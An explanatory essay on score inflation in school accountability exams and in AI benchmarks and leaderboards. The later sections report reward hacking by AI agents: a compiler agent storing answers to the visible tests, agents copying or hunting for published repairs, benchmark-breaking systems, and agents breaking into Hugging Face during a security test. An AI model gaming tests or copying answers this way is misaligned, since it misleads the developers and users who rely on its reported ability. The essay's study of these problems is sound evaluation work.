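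The 1991 study contains a better test of the cheating theory. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form, which had different questions but the same format and content. Altering answer sheets or leaking questions from the official test would not have raised scores on this form. Yet the median pupil was at the 78th percentile in mathematics both times, and reading and vocabulary scores changed by only two points. Pupils seem to have learned something that worked on any version of the new test but not on the old one, which fits coaching and reallocation better than cheating. The sample was small, and teachers could conceivably have had copies of both forms.

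Cheating is harder to rule out in Texas, where teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* raises the same objection to a later study by Jennings and Douglas Lauen, which compared pupils' results on several tests without accounting for how schools had administered them. The objection is reasonable, but the cheating that Jacob and Levitt detected in Chicago was too rare to change the city's average much, and cheating would have to be far more common to explain a state-wide gap of 0.18 to 0.34 standard deviations.

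Phelps is right that the 1991 district lacked formal sanctions, so the study is good evidence that publicity and pressure from above can inflate scores but poor evidence that formal sanctions make inflation worse. Kentucky and Texas did attach formal consequences to their exams, and both had large gaps. In Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps also objects to Koretz's description of the stakes in the late 1980s as "chicken feed", since over twenty states then withheld diplomas from pupils who failed an exam. But Ho and Polikoff write that such exams had low pass marks and allowed many retakes, and quote a 1989 verdict that the competency test was "legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb".

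Another objection is that pupils do not try hard on tests that do not count, so a gap between two tests may reflect effort. Pupils did equally well on the parallel form, which did not count, though practice on the official test may have hidden a small loss of effort. In the Chicago retest, scores also fell little or not at all in classes without suspicious answers. For Texas, Klein and colleagues point out that low effort on NAEP would have lowered scores in both 1994 and 1998, so it would not affect the gain unless pupils had started to try less.

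Finally, Phelps argues that coaching hardly works. He cites a review of 21 studies of preparation courses for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which found gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. But these courses are short, while schoolteachers have all year and can also take time from untested topics. The mathematics gain is also close to the inflation of 0.18 standard deviations for white fourth-graders in Texas. Inflation of that size is modest too, and looks dramatic mainly because the real gains were small.

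Phelps has since written that score inflation is real and common, so the remaining disagreement is over its causes. Tighter security would remove the inflation caused by leaked questions and altered answers, but not the inflation that occurs even without cheating when an exam predictably covers the same 20 standards.

### No Child Left Behind and national scores

Phelps also cites studies in which high stakes seem to have produced real learning. The economist John Bishop compared places with and without a school-leaving exam, using international tests that no school had reason to manipulate. Pupils in places with an exam scored higher, even several years before taking it. Linda Winfield of the Educational Testing Service found that white eighth-graders at schools with minimum-competency exams scored 0.29 standard deviations higher in reading on NAEP, and black eighth-graders 0.38 higher.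 She found no advantage in fourth grade. Schools and countries that adopt such exams may differ in other ways, so these comparisons cannot prove that the exams caused the higher scores.

No Child Left Behind, signed in 2002, is harder to evaluate because it applied to the whole country. *Gauging Growth* (Fuller, Wright and colleagues, 2007) compares trends in fourth-graders' scores before and after the law. The researchers found that most of the earlier growth in scores had faded since the law took effect, although gains in mathematics had persisted. The slowdown does not show that the law failed, since growth might have slowed more without it.

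The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found a better comparison. Some states already held schools accountable for their scores before 2002, so the law changed less for them than for states where this pressure was new. If the law worked, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the states new to accountability than in the others.

Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to the 59th percentile. Eighth-graders also improved somewhat in mathematics, mostly among groups that had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

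Inflated scores on state exams cannot explain these gains, because the gains appeared on NAEP. Dee and Jacob's estimate assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have stayed on their earlier paths. It is still compatible with heavy inflation on the state exams, where scores may have risen by much more than 0.23.

Fourth-grade mathematics was also where Texas had outperformed the nation on NAEP in the 1990s, although the period measured began two years before the state fully introduced TAAS. Extra pressure on schools seems to help with arithmetic more than with reading, perhaps because children learn most of their mathematics at school but pick up much of their vocabulary and general knowledge elsewhere.

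### Texas pupils at age 25

A second test shows whether pupils know more about a subject, but parents also care about what happens to their children later. The economist David Deming and three colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into college and work. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, which reported the exemptions of low-scoring pupils, is based on their study.

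Texas rated each high school largely by the share of its pupils who passed TAAS in tenth grade. A school with too few passes was rated Low-Performing, and one with many could be rated Recognized. The state kept raising the required pass rates, so the same school could be safe in one year and at risk in another. Deming and colleagues used pupils' earlier scores to predict how likely the school was to receive either rating for each year group, then compared year groups within the same school.

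Pupils scored higher on the tenth-grade mathematics exam in years when their school was in danger of the lowest rating. They were also more likely to complete a four-year degree, and they earned about 1% more at age 25. Schools had not coached them for later earnings, so the increase is unusually good evidence that something real had improved. That may not have been mathematics itself, though, because a school under pressure could also have helped by getting more pupils to graduate.

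Pressure to reach the higher rating had no benefit on average. Low-scoring pupils at schools under this pressure were less likely to complete college and earned less at 25 than similar pupils whose schools were not close to the higher rating.

Arithmetic may help explain the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 78 of 100 pupils pass and the school needs 80%. Exempting three who would fail is enough, because 78 out of 97 is just over 80%. A weak school where 40 of 100 pass and the target is 45% would have to exempt 12. Exemption is therefore an easier trick for a good school than for a weak one, which has more reason to teach. In the multitask model, the same exam can lead to useful work in one place and tricks in another if the tricks are easier there.

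These findings and those of Klein and colleagues cover the same state, exam and decade, but different grades. TAAS scores could have exaggerated how much pupils learned even though the threat of a bad rating brought some of them lasting benefits.

### Auditing an exam from the inside

Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, observes that accountability systems usually use a single set of exams both to measure what pupils know and to motivate their teachers. These purposes conflict because results are easiest to compare from year to year if the exam stays much the same, but teachers have less reason to cover the whole subject if they can predict the questions.

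Klein and colleagues suggested using one set of tests for decisions about individual pupils and another, given to samples of pupils by outsiders, for decisions about teachers and schools. They also proposed computer-based exams that draw on thousands of questions. Koretz's suggestions in 2005 included targets that schools can reach, several measures instead of one, and a larger role for professional judgement. Lazear argued that predictable targets can help pupils who find learning hard. However, such targets make the score a poor guide to how well pupils know the rest of the subject.

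States can also give a second test from time to time, which Klein and colleagues call audit testing. Like the first test, it needs protection against schools selecting who takes it. Texas tried something similar in 1999, when a sample of pupils took the Metropolitan Achievement Tests and scored slightly above the national average in most subjects. But each school had chosen which classes and pupils would take part, and the state did not publish their TAAS scores, so nobody could tell whether these pupils were typical.

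*Audit items* are unfamiliar questions that examiners mix into the ordinary exam, so no separate test is needed. They cover the same standards as the usual questions, but in ways that past papers would not have prepared pupils for. If a state always asks for the area of a rectangle in a labelled drawing, an audit item might describe a room in words and ask how much carpet it needs. Pupils who understand area should manage both, but those who have practised only the drawing will do much worse on the carpet question. All pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day and with the same stakes, so a lack of effort cannot explain the difference.

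Koretz, Jennings and several colleagues have shown that audit items can be used within a real exam, in three pilot studies of New York's state mathematics exams. The main difficulty is that an unfamiliar question may simply be harder. The 1991 study avoided this by trying its unusual questions in districts that did not use the official test. A state exam has no such outside group, because every school in the state prepares for it. Examiners can still compare schools within the state. If a school's pupils do unusually badly on the audit items for their overall score, the school has probably drilled more than most. To estimate the inflation common to all schools, examiners would need pupils from another state, or results from before the exam began to count.

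## AI models: audits, fresh test sets and leaderboard records

A released AI model stays the same until somebody retrains it, so researchers can give old models a new test, which education researchers cannot do with the pupils of ten years ago. AI researchers can write new questions in the style of an old benchmark, run old and new models on both sets, and see how much of the progress on the old questions carries over to the new ones.

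### How models get their scores

AI benchmarks are marked in different ways. For an arithmetic problem, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use these scores to promote new models and to decide which tools to buy.

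Language models learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text, much of it from the web. If somebody has posted a benchmark's questions and answers online, that text may include them, and the model may later reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can happen by accident, because the answer may be in a forum post or a program's release notes, and a filter that looks for a question's exact wording will miss a paraphrase.

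### ImageNet and GSM1k

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed to build models that correctly labelled the same 50,000 test photographs. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues suspected that years of tuning had fitted models to those photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they assembled 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

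Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A one-point lead on the old photographs became, on average, a slightly larger lead on the new ones. If the models had improved only by fitting the old photographs, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy.

A year later, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the fall to the way Recht's team had chosen the photographs. The team had asked people whether each photograph matched its label, and tried to pick photographs with the same rate of agreement as in the old set. Only a few people judged each one, so some photographs had a high rate by luck and were harder to label than others with the same rate. This error, an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, affected the second test. Correcting for it reduced the unexplained fall from about 12 points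 to about 4.

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, by up to about 8 percentage points in the later version of the study. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests contamination, but the relationship was loose. Even the families with the largest losses solved many problems that could not have been in their training data.

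Leading models soon answered nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, and developers moved to harder tests. Many of these tests used problems from real software projects, and the problems and their solutions were already public.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a fault and the project's code from before a programmer fixed it. The model does not see the tests its repair must pass, which check that the repair fixes the fault and doesn't break anything that worked before.

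Some of the original problems were impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 original problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported their score on it whenever they released a leading model.

Progress then slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit published that February. OpenAI examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or 82 of them:

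- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the repair. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a working repair with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things the description left out. One programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.
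- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

Some models solved problems using information that the problem descriptions left out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by luck.

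OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so a second program checked the strongest cases for hints. The published examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not say how many problems each model had memorized.

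Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so a score can look reasonable while both errors are large. The two errors also interact. When a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original repair can pass, while a better programmer that doesn't remember it will fail. Among top scores, where most of the easy problems were already solved, a higher score increasingly reflected more exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor.

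### Where SWE-bench Pro stands

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

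If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have gotten at least 10 points of its score from broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. One explanation is that some tests were too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found this to be the most common fault. One task required that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. An audit of problems that models fail, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find tests that are too strict, while a random sample can also catch tests that are too lenient.

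Copying also raised scores. Agents with internet access could download the original repairs from the code-sharing site GitHub. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the published repair in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, so copying had added 114 tasks, or 15.6 points, to its score.

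These faults affected rankings too. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that after the change, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. By contrast, the ImageNet retest had left the order of models almost unchanged.

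Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version in October 2026. Their 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that automated audits had flagged. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original repair had to solve the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on scores |
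|---|---|---|
| The marking program or its setup was faulty | 247 | Lowers them |
| The tests required something the instructions omitted | 141 | Lowers them |
| The tests left part of the task unchecked | 34 | Raises them |
| The instructions gave away part of the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| The instructions contradicted the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lowered scores were far more common, but the table does not show how many points each kind was worth. Many of the 247 repairs were small changes to marking files. The table also leaves out copying from the web, which could affect any task.

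The new version blocks the internet while the agent works and grades the agent's repair on a clean copy of the system. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. On 51 especially hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

The 99.4% shows that blocking downloads did not make the leading models fail. They may still have relied on memory, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, because the original repairs are older than the models. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in its February audit, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair. That is some reassurance, though companies have released many models since. The benchmark can still compare smaller and cheaper systems, but the best systems now score too close to the maximum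 for it to distinguish between them.

### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates a score for each model so that the difference between two scores, $d$, predicts how often the first model will win:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

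A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, excluding ties. Visitors keep asking new questions, so nobody can memorise the answers. But a company can learn what visitors like, and it can choose which of its models to enter.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under code names and could then publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

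Models also appeared at very different rates. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%. A company whose models appear more often gets more of the visitors' requests to learn from. To test how useful these requests could be, the team trained versions of one model on different proportions of Arena data. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

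Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors better answers. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the training experiment did not measure human votes. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena needs those companies to supply models.

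### The best of 27

The main dispute was over how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing the best. Suppose all the versions are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. If it follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ versions will on average score too high by

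$$E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

standard errors, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $x$. For 27 versions, $E_n$ is almost exactly 2.

Converting this to points requires the standard error. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that was the usual 95% margin, the standard error was about 11 points. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5.

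| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A model whose score is 22 points too high would appear to win 53% of its votes against an equally good model. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places up the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues' two identical entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that a gap of this size is ordinary statistical noise. A company that may discard the lower score benefits from that noise because it can keep the higher one.

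Singh and colleagues also reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the results depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The table supports Arena for equally good versions, since even 50 versions with few votes produce a gain of only 25 points.

Real versions differ, however, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the error. The best of 27 versions will appear to be about 31 points above the average, and about half of that lead will remain after a new round of voting. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena sees finding the better version as a benefit of testing, and it is a benefit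 if visitors' votes are a good guide to what the model's users need.

Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Waiting for new votes is a good remedy for luck, because those votes are independent of the company's choice of which version to release. It doesn't help when a version wins because the company has learned what Arena's visitors like.

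### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The programmer Simon Willison at first thought this was the released model, but corrected himself after noticing that the announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", according to his *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

Meta had customised that version to appeal to human judges. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes likely features such as detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting. Arena offers a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated advantage a model gains from presentation. With this adjustment, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released version, which Arena then added, ranked 32nd.

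Three days after the release, Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Arena was changing its own rules. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. It had labelled the entry "Experimental", and the rules did not expressly forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the model in second place was unavailable to download.

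People may have preferred the customised model's answers, so the votes were not necessarily wrong, but the score was misleading because it belonged to a different product from the one released. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many benchmarks, ranked the released model 15th of 101 models at its release, well below second place. Nobody outside the two organisations knows the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so it is unclear how much luck contributed to the 1,417.

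### Visible and hidden tests

Programmers who give a large job to a coding agent often cannot read all the code it writes, so they rely on automatic tests. The agent can usually run the same tests and revise its code until it passes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably passing such tests shows that the code works. They set 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system, and wrote two sets of tests for each.

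The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group rows. The hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require, such as joining two tables and then grouping the result. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database written by an agent passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

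In one extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning earning a reward without doing the intended work. The term is too broad here. Combining features is harder than providing them separately, so even an honest but limited programmer would have a gap. Audit items in school exams have the same problem. When the researchers added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points and the gaps for several other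 tasks barely changed. Better tests helped when the agent could do the work but the original tests hadn't required it. The researchers also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and most failures came from incomplete work.

The gap was smaller for stronger models because they did better on the hidden tests. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which better models were more likely to exploit public answers, because the agents in that experiment could open a file containing the answers.

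### Agents that look for the answer

Some agents search for an existing solution even when none is available. In a November study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models from Chinese companies 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison. Gui had cut off the internet and removed each project's later history, which would have contained the repair. Each model attempted each task three times.

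Nearly every model looked for the existing repair in the project's records, on the blocked internet or elsewhere on the computer. Models did this more often on harder tasks, and none did it on two of the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts, apart from one kind of search that Gui considered a normal part of that task. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

The study counted attempts to find an answer, none of which could raise a score because no answer was available. It also used tasks chosen to be hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so its results don't show how common the behaviour is in everyday work. Some of the searches it counted, such as listing the software installed on a computer, can have an honest purpose. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training, when they practised on tasks whose answers they could find. This is plausible because searching would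 have earned rewards there, but the study did not compare models trained with and without access to such answers.

The marking itself can be a weak point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system that looks for flaws in benchmarks and used it to get near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular ones without solving a single task. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

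Even rare rule-breaking can dominate a leaderboard, because a leaderboard shows the top scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which American flights will leave late. They tested the resulting programs on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that a program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Without those 10 runs, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. The program the agents started with scored 0.715.

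The rule-breakers had no access to the hidden flights. Some had trained on data from the same year that the rules reserved for checking, and this did improve their predictions for that year. The gains made within the rules were also partly specific to that year. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement carried over.

### Progress on new tests

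Despite these faults, results on newer tests show that much of AI progress is real. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick and a model that OpenAI released the same month both scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 96%. The organisers keep the puzzles they use for official scores off the public web, so contamination is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, Maverick scored 28% and the best model now scores 95%.

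Coding agents also do well on tasks they are unlikely to have seen. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 new tasks for large software projects. A typical request is 148 words long, while the engineer's solution changes 471 lines of code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, even though Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models.

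Those scores are much lower than the ones on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. Fable 5.1 earned 46.5% on Pigott's tasks, which shows that a model can come close to the maximum on one benchmark and still fail at much of the work engineers would give it. The difference does not measure score inflation, because Pigott's tasks are harder by design and give partial credit. Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro but 17 points behind on Pigott's tasks, so a buyer who looked at only one leaderboard could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

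Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, with checks for leaks, a list of any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. This conflicts with the usual protection against contamination, keeping the tasks secret. Because SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, outsiders could find its lenient tests, but models could also copy the solutions. Pigott published 24 of the 100 new tasks, with their marking programs, and kept the other 76 private.

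## Surveys and interviews: how schools, teachers and engineers changed their work

Audits of AI benchmarks examine questions, answers and programs, so researchers who want to know how a score changed people's work have to ask those people or watch them. People can flatter themselves in their answers, as the Kenyan teachers seem to have done about homework. An answer deserves more trust when it makes the speaker look less impressive, and some teachers have given answers of this kind about tests.

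### What teachers credited for rising scores

For *Perceived Effects of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program* (1996), Koretz, Mitchell and colleagues asked Maryland teachers why scores on the state's exam had risen at their schools. About half said practice tests and familiarity with the exam had contributed significantly, while only 15–20% said the same of improvements in pupils' knowledge and skills.

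Most teachers supported the exam as a way to reform schools, so they had less reason to discredit its results than opponents would have. Large majorities of teachers and principals thought it had been at least somewhat successful in improving instruction. Teachers can believe both that their lessons are getting better and that the first jump in scores came mostly from practice, without contradiction. Koretz and colleagues concluded only that the early gains may have been inflated.

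If an unusual exam format confuses pupils in its first year, their scores understate what they know, and practice with the format makes later scores more accurate. The rise in scores still exaggerates how much pupils have learned since, because part of it only corrects the low starting point.

Kentucky's teachers gave a similar explanation for rising scores on KIRIS, the state exam whose reading gains did not appear on the national test. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues reported that teachers credited the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. KIRIS relied heavily on tasks other than multiple choice, so changing the type of question had not removed the advantage of practice. Teachers may misjudge why their pupils improved, and pupils may not try hard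 on a test that does not count, but neither problem explains why the survey and the national test both point to inflation.

The Kentucky survey also recorded effects that an average score would not show. Teachers said expectations had risen for all pupils, but more for high achievers than for low achievers or pupils in special education. Most principals found the programme a burden, but most also thought its benefits matched or outweighed the burden.

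### Stakes and lesson time

In early 2001, Joseph Pedulla and colleagues at Boston College surveyed teachers across the United States. About 4,200 replied, a response rate of 35%. The researchers grouped states by the stakes for schools or teachers and, separately, by the stakes for pupils (ASCD, *State-Mandated Testing*, 2003). Teachers in high-, moderate- and low-stakes states described similar responses to testing, but Lisa Abrams, one of the researchers, told *Education Week* that "it was the intensity that seems to vary".

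The multitask model predicts stronger responses where stakes are higher. Teachers in low-stakes states also changed their work, which supports Koretz's view that pressure does not require formal penalties.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. If 60% of those who replied agreed with a statement, the share among all 12,000 could be anywhere from 21% to 86%, depending on what the teachers who didn't reply thought. Pedulla weighted the answers to match the national population of teachers, but weighting would not correct the results if annoyed teachers were more likely to reply. The comparison between groups of states is more reliable than any single percentage, as long as the same sort of teacher replied in each group.

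The team also interviewed educators in three states where the tests carried different stakes. According to Education Week, the interviewees said that testing had reduced creativity in teaching, increased test preparation and favoured covering many topics over studying a few in depth. In all three states they reported more harm than benefit to pupils, including stress and too much testing. But most teachers in the national survey did not agree that state tests were causing many pupils to drop out or repeat a grade, so they were evidently not endorsing every criticism of tests in the survey.

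Teachers may also find a state's standards, its official list of what to teach, more useful than its tests. *A Survey of Teachers' Perspectives on High-Stakes Testing in Colorado* (Taylor, Shepard and colleagues, 2003) drew a random sample of 1,000 teachers. These teachers thought the standards had done more to improve instruction than the tests had. They said they had added important content to their lessons because of the standards, and that the teaching of writing had improved. A state could in principle have standards without high-stakes tests, but nobody knows whether teachers would give the standards as much attention.

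After schools came to be judged by reading and mathematics under No Child Left Behind, the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, asked 349 school districts how they had changed their timetables. According to its 2007 report, 62% of districts said they had increased elementary-school time for English or mathematics since 2001–02, and 44% said they had taken time from other subjects or from activities such as lunch and breaks. Districts that made cuts removed an average of 145 minutes a week, about half an hour a day.

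This is a large shift in teaching time, but the figures depend on officials' memories of a timetable from five years earlier. They also don't show how much learning pupils lost. Children can read about volcanoes or the Civil War in an English lesson, and in Andhra Pradesh better reading and mathematics seem to have helped pupils in unrewarded subjects.

In Kentucky, researchers could compare teaching in tested and untested grades without relying on teachers' memories. To save money, the state tested some subjects in grades 4, 7 and 11 and others in grades 5, 8 and 11. *Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Accountability When Testing in "Milepost" Grades* reports substantial differences in practice between tested and untested grades. Fourth-grade and fifth-grade teachers can work in the same school, with the same principal and similar pupils, so general trends in teaching are unlikely to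 explain these differences.

### How a Texas school sorted its pupils

Survey questions cover categories that researchers have already thought of. Jennifer Booher-Jennings, then a sociology graduate student at Columbia University, instead spent months watching a Texas elementary school prepare for TAKS, the state exam that had replaced TAAS. She promised to keep the school's name secret. The newspaper columnist Joshua Benton described her observations in *TAKS push not so equal*.

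In the autumn, teachers gave pupils a practice exam and used the results to sort them by their chances of passing TAKS, which generally required answering 65–70% of the questions correctly. Pupils who scored just below that mark were the "bubble kids".

| Pupils | What the school did for them |
|---|---|
| Likely to pass | Gave them little extra attention |
| Just below the pass mark | Provided sessions with the reading specialist, tutoring after school and on Saturdays, small-group teaching, and extra reading time with librarians and the PE teacher |
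| Far below the pass mark | Gave them much less help |
| In special education with scores that did not count, or new to the school after October | Gave them little extra attention |

Booher-Jennings reports in *Below the bubble* (2005) that staff also tried to protect the school's rating by referring pupils for special education. The Florida records showed more pupils moving into categories that did not count, and her observations show that teachers made such referrals with the rating in mind.

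The teachers openly explained their calculations about their third-grade pupils, most of whom were eight or nine years old. One pointed out that a child who improved from 22% to 40% would still be nowhere near passing, while a child at 60% was "in shooting range". Another said of a pupil who had scored 25%, "What's the point in trying to get her to grade level?" That teacher thought it would take two years to get her through the test.

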